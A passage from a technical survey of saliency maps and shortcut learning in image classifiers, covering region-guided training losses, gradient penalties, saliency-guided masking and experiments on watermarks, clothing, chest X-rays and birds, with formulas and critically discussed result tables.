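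Bacha and George search the training images instead, which is where a missing shortcut can still be found. Their method starts by asking which training images influenced a particular prediction. Let $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$ be the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights for a test image and a training image. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between them:

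$$s = \frac{g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}}}{\|g_{\text{test}}\|\,\|g_{\text{train}}\|}$$

If $s$ is positive, a small training step on the training image also lowers the loss on the test image. The gradient of $s$ with respect to the training image's pixels gives a saliency map of the training image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their maps highlighted the square. For another sheep that the network labelled "dog", the method found a Dalmatian that resembled the sheep, and a picture with both a dog and a sheep.

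Bacha and George tested these maps by keeping only the highest-ranked 20% of pixels in an influential training image, replacing the rest with an average value and training the network for one more step. Across 1,000 pairs of images, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels remained statistically clear until they kept 70% of the pixels.

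A red square is conspicuous, so these maps could have the same weakness as the maps of watermarks, but a further experiment by Bacha and George counts against this. As they increased the share of training images with the square, the network recognised fewer ordinary sheep, and the maps gave the square more importance. The square looked the same throughout, so its appearance alone can't explain why its importance increased.

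## Training with marked regions, from 2017

An engineer who finds that a classifier relies on a watermark can collect new pictures, edit the old ones, or keep them unchanged and tell the training program which parts matter. The last approach is called region guidance, or explanation-guided learning. It uses region masks, in which a person has marked the pixels that should, or should not, affect the label.

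The training program can use a mask to constrain the saliency map. It computes the map at each step and adds to the loss when the map highlights the wrong pixels. It can also use the mask to change the picture, for instance by blanking out everything except the horse. Constraining the map helps only if a better map means the classifier relies on better evidence, and several experiments suggest that this often isn't so.

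### Penalising gradients on irrelevant pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the input gradient on pixels that someone had marked as irrelevant. Their loss is

$$L = \sum_{n,k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

For picture $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, so the first term is the cross-entropy. The mask value $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The second term penalizes the squared gradient at each pixel $x_{nd}$ marked as irrelevant. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. A picture without a mask has $A_{nd}=0$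 everywhere and contributes only its cross-entropy.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink irrelevant gradients rather than enlarge relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. A small one may be correct when the input is far from the classifier's decision boundary.

Summing the log-probabilities over all classes keeps a classifier from escaping most of the penalty by becoming very confident. Take a classifier with only two classes, horse and cow, that gives "horse" a probability of $P$, and let $s$ be the horse logit minus the cow logit. The gradient of $\log P$ is $(1-P)\nabla s$, which at $P = 0.99$ is only 1% of $\nabla s$. The gradient of the sum is $(1-2P)\nabla s$, which is still 98% of the size of $\nabla s$. In practice, Ross and colleagues found the sum only slightly more stable. Using probabilities also prevents the network from satisfying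 the penalty by adding the same function to every logit.

They tested the method on Decoy MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner. In the training pictures, the square's shade depended on the digit, from 255 (white) for 0 down to 30 for 9. In the test pictures, the shade was random. A small network trained without the penalty classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly, but only 55% of the test pictures. The same kind of network reached 96% on ordinary digits. When masks marked the squares as irrelevant, training with the penalty raised accuracy on the decoy test pictures to that level.

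The strength $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose. Developers usually try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out pictures, but this fails if those pictures also contain the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend making the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty roughly equal in size, and found that being off by a factor of ten did little harm. With a much larger penalty, the network ignored the labels and did no better than guessing.

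Training with masks can work when only a small share of the pictures have them. In an experiment with tiny coloured pictures, a network could classify perfectly by checking either whether the four corners had the same colour or whether three pixels at the top all had different colours. Without masks, it always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 pictures, 5% of the set, made it learn the other rule, and 50 pictures were enough if every training batch included some of them.

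If nobody knows what to mark, the procedure can generate its own masks. It trains one network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, and trains another network to avoid them. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already had normal accuracy. Some later networks went back to using the squares. A person still has to decide which network uses the right evidence.

Decoy MNIST is a favourable test because the squares never touch the digits, their positions are known exactly, and the digits are easy to recognise without them.

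### Other maps and a way around them

Later methods applied similar losses to other maps. GAIN (2018), short for guided attention inference network, made Grad-CAM part of the training. It hid the region that the map highlighted and penalised the network for still recognising the object in the rest of the image, which pushed the map to cover the whole object. An extended version also compared the map with region masks. In 2019, Selvaraju and colleagues introduced HINT for networks that answer questions about photographs. It trained them to be most sensitive to the regions that people considered important. CDEP (2020) penalised an importance score for a group of pixels instead of the gradients of single pixels. It calculated the score by following the group's contribution through the network's layers.

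The work of drawing masks limits all of these methods. In 2023, Rao and colleagues therefore used bounding boxes, which take far less work than exact outlines, and tested guidance with boxes on as few as 1% of the training pictures. A box also contains some background, so their preferred loss only encouraged positive attribution to fall inside the box, without pushing it to fill the box evenly.

A loss on the map can succeed without removing the shortcut. Suppose $p$ measures a network's evidence of a watermark, with a value of 2 when the watermark is present and 0 when it isn't, and $h$ measures the evidence of a horse, from 0 to 1. The network's horse score is

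$$S = 4\min(p, 1) + 0.1h$$

In a picture with a watermark, a small change to $p$ has no effect, because $\min(p,1)$ stays at 1. The gradient on the watermark is therefore zero, the whole gradient map lies on the horse, and the penalty corrects nothing. But removing the watermark lowers the score by 4, while removing the horse lowers it by 0.1 at most. Ross and colleagues note that gradients describe a model only to first order, and in practice this means the penalty can miss a model's reliance on a marked region. On Decoy MNIST, the network had to tell ten shades of grey apart, which is harder with flat stretches of this kind. This may be one reason the penalty worked so well there.

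Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, raise a different objection, that the label loss and the map loss can pull a weight in opposite directions and leave it almost unchanged. They trained 30 networks in each of several settings, with few training pictures. Some pictures showed simple shapes, and others showed two bird species that look alike except for beak size. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues rarely did better than training on labels alone. Tao and Shokri also cite two earlier studies with similar findings, one of them the CDEP paper.

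This is consistent with the Decoy MNIST result. Most of these pictures contained no planted shortcut, so the penalty had little to remove. Keeping the gradient small outside the beak also doesn't teach a network which beak belongs to which bird.

### Matching the regions people choose

A mask around a horse marks every part of the animal as equally relevant. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used finer markings from two online games. In Clicktionary, one player reveals parts of a picture and another tries to recognise the object as soon as possible. ClickMe, which replaces the second player with a neural network, produced maps for 196,499 pictures. In these maps, a pixel's value is the probability that a player selects it.

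These maps show what people consider useful for recognising an object, not simply where they look. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), which introduced Clicktionary, found that the maps were at best weakly related to maps of human eye movements and had little in common with the relevance maps of VGG16.

Fel and colleagues compared the human maps with the input gradients of 84 networks. They computed the rank correlation between the two maps of each picture and divided it by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the human players. The closest match was a DenseNet121, at 38%. More accurate networks tended to match the human maps less closely. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy, reached only 22%. But the measure partly reflects position, since people tend to choose the middle of a picture. The average of all the human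 maps, used for every picture, scored higher than about half of the networks.

To bring the maps closer together, Fel and colleagues added this term to the usual loss:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{i} \left\| \left(z(\mathcal{P}_i(g))\right)^+ - \left(z(\mathcal{P}_i(\phi))\right)^+ \right\|_2$$

Here $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the human map. The function $\mathcal{P}_i$ shrinks and blurs a map to the $i$-th of several sizes, so the loss compares fine details and overall layout. The function $z$ subtracts a map's average and divides by its standard deviation, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero.

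The standardisation deals with the problem that led Ross and colleagues to penalise only irrelevant pixels. Suppose a human map has the values 0, 0, 0 and 4, and a network's gradient map has 0, 0, 0 and 0.004. After standardisation, both become 0, 0, 0 and about 1.73. The loss can therefore favour a gradient in the right place without requiring it to be a particular size.

The researchers trained four networks this way, using the ordinary loss for pictures without human maps. A vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4 points. They also describe clear accuracy gains for VGG16 and ResNet50, while EfficientNetB0 improved only slightly. They checked that VGG16 and ResNet50 matched their published accuracy when trained on the same schedule without the human maps. They report no such check for the transformer, so the schedule may account for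 some of its gain.

The higher agreement was to be expected, because the test used the same kind of gradient map as the training. A separate experiment gives better evidence of a change in behaviour. In it, 199 people saw pictures that revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players considered important, and had 550 milliseconds to decide whether there was an animal. The retrained transformer's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels in much the same way as people's did, although its training did not require this, while the original transformer needed more of the picture.

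These experiments show that the networks became more like people in some respects, but they didn't test whether people could predict the networks' answers any better.

### Training on the object alone

Training on images with the background blanked out doesn't require a saliency map. Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations* to get clearer pictures of what a network has learned. They trained four ResNet18 networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a photograph collection that includes object outlines, and tested all four on ordinary photographs.

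| Training pictures | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.49% | 94.81% |
| Black backgrounds | 99.62% | 83.55% |
| Random noise as background | 99.69% | 78.95% |
| Half unchanged, half with black backgrounds | 99.95% | 88.84% |

They then generated an image to excite each class output, with very little regularisation. The ordinary network's images were mostly noise. For the network trained on black backgrounds, the "cat" image had ears and eyes, and the "potted plant" image had an orange pot with green leaves. The mixed network's images were also clear, but included things around the object, such as part of a table. Training with noise backgrounds improved the images much less.

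Nielsen and colleagues judged the images by eye and say that numerical tests should follow. Their method improved accuracy only in training, although they claim it improved accuracy overall. On ordinary photographs, the black-background network made about three times as many mistakes as the standard one. It was never trained on real backgrounds, so it may have mistaken furniture or leaves for parts of an object, and it couldn't learn any useful context. Nielsen and colleagues argue that such networks generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they didn't test this. The mixed network's smaller loss suggests that classifiers should be trained on both versions of each picture.

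Tao and Shokri also use a masked picture, but its features serve as a target. In one step, their program trains the whole network on labels. In the next, it runs the same picture with only the marked region visible, and adjusts a single added layer so that the full picture's features resemble those of the masked one. The two losses therefore no longer change the same weights at the same time.

They trained networks to tell foxes with triangular heads from cats with round heads, then tested them on bare triangles and circles. A network that had learned the intended rule should do well on both. These are the average accuracies with equal numbers of foxes and cats in training:

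| Training pictures | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Masked picture as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

The advantage is large but shrinks as the labels provide more information. The pictures are very simple, and the method's designers ran the comparison themselves. Some of the gain may come from the alternating steps, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the masked pictures.

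### Clothes on borrowed backgrounds

Viviano and colleagues had already questioned the link between maps and performance in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2021). They found that guidance could help when the test data differed from the training data, but could do harm when they didn't. Models whose maps focused better on the relevant region were not necessarily more accurate on the differing test data.

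Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, investigated this with a controlled experiment at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They pasted pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a collection with ten classes, onto photographs from CIFAR-10. The classifier had to name the item of clothing. Its outline was known exactly and served as the region mask. Each version of the dataset had one of three shortcuts:

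- a coloured square in the upper left corner
- a background whose subject matched the clothing class, such as one kind of animal for one kind of garment
- a colour cast over the entire picture.

The shortcut pointed to the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. One test set kept the same percentage. In another, the shortcut was random, so it matched the class only 10% of the time. A third test set had no shortcut.

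Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer that had already learned from a large photograph collection. They added one of four losses, which they took from a 2022 method called VisFIS:

| Added loss | What it asks of the network | How it uses the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Name the clothing when the rest of the picture is a uniform background | Changes the picture |
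| Uncertainty | Give all ten classes equal probability when a disc covers the clothing | Changes the picture |
| Invariance | Keep the gradient map off everything outside the clothing | Constrains the map |
| Alignment | Make the gradient map match the shape of the clothing | Constrains the map |

They also tried all four losses together. For each loss they tested five strengths, with five training runs each, and reported the strength with the best accuracy on the random-shortcut test set. Choosing the strength by test accuracy probably overstates the gains slightly, but it gives every loss the same advantage.

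As planned, making the shortcuts more reliable in training raised ResNet18's accuracy on pictures with the same shortcut and lowered it on pictures with a random one, most of all for the square and the colour cast. Sufficiency improved accuracy under random shortcuts the most, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 points for the two map losses. The gains were largest when the shortcut was strong and close to zero when there was no shortcut.

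The methods that most improved the attribution maps were not the best for accuracy. Invariance and Alignment increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency increased it only modestly.

A more direct test measured how much the networks relied on the clothing rather than the shortcut. The researchers tested each network on the clothing without the shortcut, then on the shortcut without the clothing, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. If a network is right on 70% of the clothing pictures and 40% of the shortcut pictures, its preference for clothing is 30 points. The sufficiency loss shifted this preference towards the clothing more reliably than any other single loss, chiefly for the square and for strongly predictive backgrounds. The map losses produced smaller and less regular shifts. The vision transformer's results led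 to the same conclusions, although its accuracy started higher and had less room to improve.

If the coloured square indicates the correct class for 95% of the training pictures, a network that looks only at the square can reach a cross-entropy of about 0.31 on the complete pictures. The clothing-only pictures have no square, so the network can do no better there than give each class a probability of 10%, for a loss of about 2.3. It can reduce that loss only by learning to recognise clothing. The map losses never require a correct answer without the shortcut, so a network with flat responses to the square, like the one in the watermark example, can satisfy them and still use the square.

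The researchers' maps fit this explanation. They used the input gradient in training and then examined six kinds of map. The improvement carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients, but less well to occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the picture. One would expect this if training had changed the gradients more than the network's reliance on each region. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this effect to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it.

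Changing the picture doesn't always help either. The uncertainty loss rarely improved accuracy. A network may be able to satisfy it by using the shortcut only when the picture also contains something that looks like clothing. Combining all four losses improved some results with the square but often lowered accuracy further when the shortcut was still reliable. The researchers tuned each loss separately, so a better combination may exist.

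Colour casts were the hardest shortcut to remove, because the tint also covers the clothing, and region masks can separate a shortcut from an object only if the two are in different places. Blanking out the background leaves the tint on a shirt, so a network can still use it to predict the class. A map loss doesn't prevent this either, because it penalises attribution only outside the clothing.

Improving the network's behaviour did not make its maps more faithful either. When backgrounds were strongly predictive, Sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but all six kinds of map did worse on a test that disturbs pixels in ranked order. The original network's maps could be very faithful because they correctly marked the background it was using as a shortcut.

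The synthetic pictures make these comparisons possible, but they also favour Sufficiency, because every mask is exact and clothing is recognisable without context. In a real photograph, removing the background may remove something a person would legitimately use, as it perhaps did for Nielsen and colleagues. The strength of a real shortcut is also rarely known, and a dataset may contain several. The experiment used only the input gradient as the training map, so training with Grad-CAM might change the classifier's behaviour more. Dembinsky and colleagues warn against reading the results as a case against all guidance, and point to work on images of cracks in which the masks came from the physics of the material.

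Another comparison from 2026 also favours changing the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of correcting a classifier, on synthetic and real pictures. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited pictures to the training set to break the link between the shortcut and the label. Bender helped to develop this method, and the study didn't include losses based on region masks. It does confirm the difficulty that Ross and colleagues had in choosing $\lambda_1$. When almost all the validation pictures contain the shortcut, there are too few without it to show which setting works.

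### Chest X-rays and masks from language

In medicine, region masks often exist because radiologists have drawn boxes around what they found. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, used 15,000 chest X-rays with boxes for 14 kinds of abnormality. One scan can show several kinds, so they computed a separate Grad-CAM map for each and compared it only with the boxes for that abnormality. Otherwise, training could reward the network for using a lung lesion to diagnose an enlarged heart.

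Their loss scales each map from 0 to 1, discards values below 0.5 and computes the share of the remaining total that lies outside the boxes. If the remaining values are 1.0 and 0.6 inside the boxes and 0.8 outside, the loss is 0.8/2.4, or one third. A box usually contains healthy tissue too, so the loss doesn't penalize a map for covering only part of it.

The table compares networks trained without guidance to networks trained with guidance at its strongest setting. The F1 score combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of actual findings that the network reports.

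| Network | Share of Grad-CAM map inside the boxes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

The maps shifted a great deal but the diagnoses hardly changed, as with the map losses in the clothing experiment. Most of the shift had already occurred at the weakest setting, a tenth of the strongest, where EfficientNet-B1's share was 0.553. Each network was trained only once at each setting, so differences of one or two points in the F1 score may be due to chance.

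Faruqui and Dubey acknowledge that better-placed Grad-CAM maps don't prove that the network relies on the lesion. The test scans came from the same collection as the training scans, so any shortcut in the collection would have helped the network on both. The transformers' maps need extra caution because tokens mix information from different parts of the image, so a map can highlight the lesion while the evidence comes from elsewhere. Hiding the lesion or testing on scans from another hospital would be more informative.

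Most photograph collections have no boxes marking the relevant regions, so GALS, which Petryk and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets its masks from a text description of the class. It gives CLIP, the image-and-text network, a photograph and a phrase such as "a photo of a bird", then computes a map of the regions that match the phrase. Training then penalizes a smaller classifier for attending to other regions.

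In *PARIC*, Nautiyal, Arranz Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) argue that a single map conveys too much certainty, since the same phrase fits many pictures and the same picture fits many phrases. Their version treats CLIP's descriptions of the picture and the phrase as uncertain, draws 50 samples, makes a Grad-CAM map from each and uses the average or the median. They compared it with GALS over five runs on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear on water and land birds on land. When every training picture followed this pattern, the median version was right 96.80% of the time and GALS 96.65%. When 5% of the training pictures broke it, the median version was right 96.91% of the time and GALS 96.93%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

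The result tables include no classifier trained without guidance, so readers can't tell from them how much the language masks help. The tables also list accuracy by type of bird but not separately for birds on the wrong background, which would directly test reliance on the background. Language masks remove most of the labour, but they make the classifier dependent on CLIP. If CLIP associates water birds with water, its map may mark the water as relevant, and training with that guidance could then produce the reliance on background it was meant to prevent.

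## Training with gradient penalties and masking, from 2018

Most photograph collections have no region masks, so several groups have tried to make a classifier's maps clearer using only the labels. Some penalise large input gradients everywhere, while others train the network to make the same prediction when the pixels with the smallest gradients are removed. Neither method distinguishes a horse from a watermark, because nobody has marked which pixels should matter. At best, the map shows more clearly what the network relies on, even if that is the wrong evidence.

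### A gradient penalty without masks

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a conference paper of 2018, extended the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* to every pixel. Their loss is

$$L = H(y,\hat y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x H(y,\hat y)\|_2^2$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy between the label $y$ and the predicted probabilities $\hat y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term adds up the squared rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. Drucker and Le Cun proposed this penalty in 1992 as "double backpropagation". After a backward pass computes the gradient, a second differentiation computes how each weight affects the gradient's size. Each training batch took slightly more than twice as long as usual.

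A two-pixel example shows how the penalty can remove noise. Suppose neighbouring pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value in the training pictures. The scores $5x_1 - 3x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ are then equal on every training picture, but their gradient maps differ. The first map has a strongly positive pixel beside a strongly negative one, while the second is an even patch. The squared gradients add up to 34 for the first and 2 for the second, so training with the penalty favours the second.

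The same preference could also favour a shortcut. A watermark that changes a pixel by 1 can raise the score by 4 with a gradient of 4, while a faint patch of fur that changes a pixel by 0.1 needs a gradient of 40.

Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that noisy maps indicate a fault in the network, and that smoothing a map afterwards may hide the network's sensitivity to background pixels. Attackers use the same gradients to find small changes that fool a classifier. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) restates the hypothesis that smoother gradients would make a network easier to interpret and harder to fool.

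The study with human participants tested this only indirectly. Eleven participants each saw 30 pictures of digits that an attack had altered to make a network misclassify them. Without knowing the original label, they gave the two answers they found most plausible. The table shows how often they put the network's wrong answer first ("fooled"), and how often they either considered it plausible or found the picture unrecognisable ("reasonable"). SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The distilled network was trained on another network's softened probabilities.

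| Pictures and answer | Normal network | Distilled network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fooled | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST, reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN, fooled | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN, reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

The attacks follow the gradient, so these results suggest that the penalised network's gradients point towards changes that people recognise as digits. But the evidence is weak. The p-values for the difference in unreasonable mistakes between the normal and penalised networks were 0.07 and 0.08, and counting unrecognisable pictures as reasonable mistakes is generous. Nobody in the study used a saliency map to understand a prediction. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the maps only by eye and made no quantitative claims about them, whereas the 65 students in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* rated gradient maps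 directly.

For years the penalty worked poorly on large photograph collections. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trace much of the problem to the ReLU. A version of the penalty sharply reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, but a copy with smooth activation functions trained well. This is probably because differentiating a ReLU network's gradient misses the jumps in it.

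On a Swin transformer, which has smooth activations, the penalty lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 84.19% to 77.78% and made training batches take about two and a half times as long. The gradients looked less like static and more like the photographs, with most of their strength on edges. However, the randomisation tests showed that a map can trace edges and still depend very little on what the network has learned. The main experiments measure resistance to attack, not whether the maps are faithful.

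### Saliency-guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, use the gradient to decide which pixels the network should be able to do without. For each batch of pictures, the training program carries out these steps:

1. Compute the input gradient of each picture $X$ and rank the pixels by it.
2. Replace the lowest-ranked pixels, half of them in the image experiments, with random values to make a masked picture $\tilde X$.
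3. Run the network $f$ on both pictures and compute

$$L = H\bigl(y, f(X)\bigr) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\bigl(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\bigr)$$

4. Adjust the weights to lower this loss.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. If the full picture gives "horse" 0.9 and "cow" 0.1, and the masked one gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

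It is zero when the two sets match. Ismail and colleagues found that $\lambda = 1$ worked well throughout. The paper's formula ranks raw gradient values, which would put strongly negative ones at the bottom, although the text treats those as informative.

Because saliency-guided training removes pixels, its loss can detect reliance on pixels that a penalty on the map would miss. The watermark classifier with a flat response had a zero gradient on the watermark but lost most of its score without it. Saliency-guided training would mask the watermark, which would change the prediction and raise the divergence. To lower the loss, the network would have to stop using the watermark or give it a visible gradient. With a visible gradient, the classifier would still be bad, but its map would be more faithful.

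The method had little effect on accuracy. A small network for MNIST went from 99.4% to 99.3%, a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 from 92.0% to 91.5%, and a VGG-16 for 260 bird species from 96.6% to 96.9%. The method needs more computation and twice the memory. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 118 passes through the data at 24 seconds each, or about 47 minutes, while saliency-guided training took 124 passes at 75 seconds each, or about 155 minutes.

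Ismail and colleagues judged the CIFAR-10 and bird maps by eye. They measured the effect only on MNIST, where black is a natural replacement for a missing pixel. They blacked out the highest-ranked pixels first and recorded the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area means accuracy fell faster. The area was 3,360 after ordinary training and 1,818 after saliency-guided training. Training a network normally and then fine-tuning it with the new loss gave 2,259.

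### Removing correlations between features

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026), in *SaliencyDecor*, blame noisy maps on the network's features. If several channels respond to nearly the same thing, they argue, the gradient spreads over all of them and the map blurs. They keep the masking loss, usually with 25% of pixels masked, and add whitening, which removes correlations between channels:

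$$\tilde Z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(Z - \mu)$$

Here $Z$ contains the features of a batch of pictures, $\mu$ is their averages and $\Sigma$ is their covariances. Unlike concept whitening, this version, known as ZCA whitening, keeps the new channels close to the old ones. It works on groups of 64 channels to save computation, and an extra loss penalises any remaining correlation.

For two channels $a$ and $b$ with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the new channels are roughly

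$$1.49a - 0.75b \quad\text{and}\quad 1.49b - 0.75a$$

If both old channels are at 1, both new ones are at about 0.75. If only $a$ is at 1, the new ones are at 1.49 and −0.75. Whitening therefore shrinks what the channels share and magnifies their differences. This separates two overlapping features if the differences are meaningful, but it could also amplify noise, so the gradients may not be cleaner.

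The reported test accuracies are good:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Saliency-guided | SaliencyDecor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 73.5% | 73% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 95.1% |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-18 | 94.5% | 94.7% | 96.2% |
| Birds | 93.6% | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, DeiT-Tiny | 72.4% | 72.9% | 73.1% |

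Several gains are under one point, and the table doesn't report variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, whitening without the masking loss reached only 81.40% accuracy, compared with 94.59% for ordinary training, so the combination matters. Making the decorrelation loss 100 times stronger lowered accuracy from 95.17% to 95.02%. For the transformer, whitening affects only the extra loss, and the classifier uses the original features.

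The evidence for better maps is more limited. Karkehabadi and colleagues show examples and the spread of gradient values, and they repeat the MNIST removal test. The areas were 5,353 for ordinary training, 4,459 for saliency-guided training and 3,707 for SaliencyDecor. In the experiments by Ismail and colleagues, even the ordinary network had a smaller area than SaliencyDecor had here. The two papers used different networks, so the methods can't be ranked by comparing their figures, but the difference shows how much the measure depends on the set-up.

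### Tests that repeat the training objective

Both masking methods train a network to classify images without their low-ranked pixels, and both papers then score the maps by removing high-ranked pixels. A network can do better on that test without getting a more faithful map. Suppose one classifier recognises a horse equally from its head and its legs, and another uses only the head. A perfectly faithful map marks both regions for the first classifier and only the head for the second. Covering one marked region halves the first classifier's score and reduces the second's to zero. The second gets the better result, although its map is no more faithful and it will fail on a horse whose head is hidden.

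Training with masks pushes a network towards using fewer pixels, which may explain part of the improvement on MNIST. Similarly, when training pushes most gradients towards zero, this may partly explain better scores on measures of sparsity.

An independent check has to measure something that the loss does not reward. Ismail and colleagues ran one on time series rather than images. They made ten synthetic datasets in which they knew which values carried information about the label, and trained four kinds of network on them. The table shows how precisely the maps picked out those values before and after the change in training, minus the result for a random ranking. A negative number means the maps did worse than a random ranking.

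| Network | Input gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106 → 0.168 | 0.233 → 0.291 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 → 0.118 | 0.188 → 0.245 |
| LSTM | −0.113 → −0.119 | −0.083 → −0.024 |
| Transformer | −0.054 → −0.062 | 0.061 → 0.044 |

The LSTMs are recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time. The first two networks improved with all six attribution methods, while the transformer got worse with five of them. The paper also claims that the transformers' maps marked more of the informative values, but the averages fell for four of the six methods. Since nearly all the networks were already at 99% or 100% accuracy, better classification can't explain the gains. However, a network may need only a few of the informative values, and a faithful map would then leave the others unmarked.

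Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed in 2020 that adding a function to every logit changes the gradient maps, tested a gradient penalty in a different way. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Its accuracy was 76.60% with the penalty and 78.01% without it. They also replaced the pixels ranked least important with the picture's average colour, expecting accuracy to hold up if the ranking was good. The penalised network did better than the ordinary one, but it may simply have tolerated damaged pictures better.

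They therefore repeated the test with the ordinary network making all the predictions, and used each network's gradients only to choose the pixels. The penalised network's gradients still worked better than the ordinary network's, so tolerance can't be the whole explanation. But a map made from the penalised network's gradients would miss anything that only the ordinary network relied on, such as a watermark. The result may mean that the penalised gradients mark pixels useful to most classifiers.

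This would fit Srinivas and Fleuret's idea that logits also capture what pictures of a class look like. When they generated pictures to raise a network's score for each class, a separately trained classifier recognised 80.07% of those from the penalised network and 59.47% of those from the ordinary one. They advise against using logit gradients as explanations, but recommend penalised networks to anyone who still uses those gradients.

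The *SaliencyDecor* paper reports no comparable check. Its example pictures show only that the maps look plausible, and its numerical test of them resembles its training, since both remove pixels.

### Changing only the last layer

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, found a large change in maps without training for better maps at all. They took networks that had already learned from photographs, froze everything except the final classification layer, and trained that layer with one of two losses. One was the usual cross-entropy. The other was binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

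$$-\sum_c \Bigl[t_c \log \sigma(S_c) + (1-t_c)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(S_c)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$, $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\sigma(S) = 1/(1+e^{-S})$ converts each logit into a separate probability.

Adding the same function to every logit changes this loss but not ordinary cross-entropy. In the horse example, logits of 8, 6 and 3 give a binary loss of about 9.05. Adding 5 to each logit raises the loss to 19.00, and subtracting 6 from each lowers it to 0.87, because a high logit for a wrong class now adds to the loss. Each probability also depends only on its own logit, so a map of that logit is more closely tied to the prediction.

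*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with a VGG19 altered in a way that leaves its output probabilities unchanged. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits highlight the upper left corner whatever the picture shows, while those computed from its probabilities stay the same as before. Gairola and colleagues built two final layers that always give the same predictions as each other, and scored their relevance maps at 65.7% and 11.9%.

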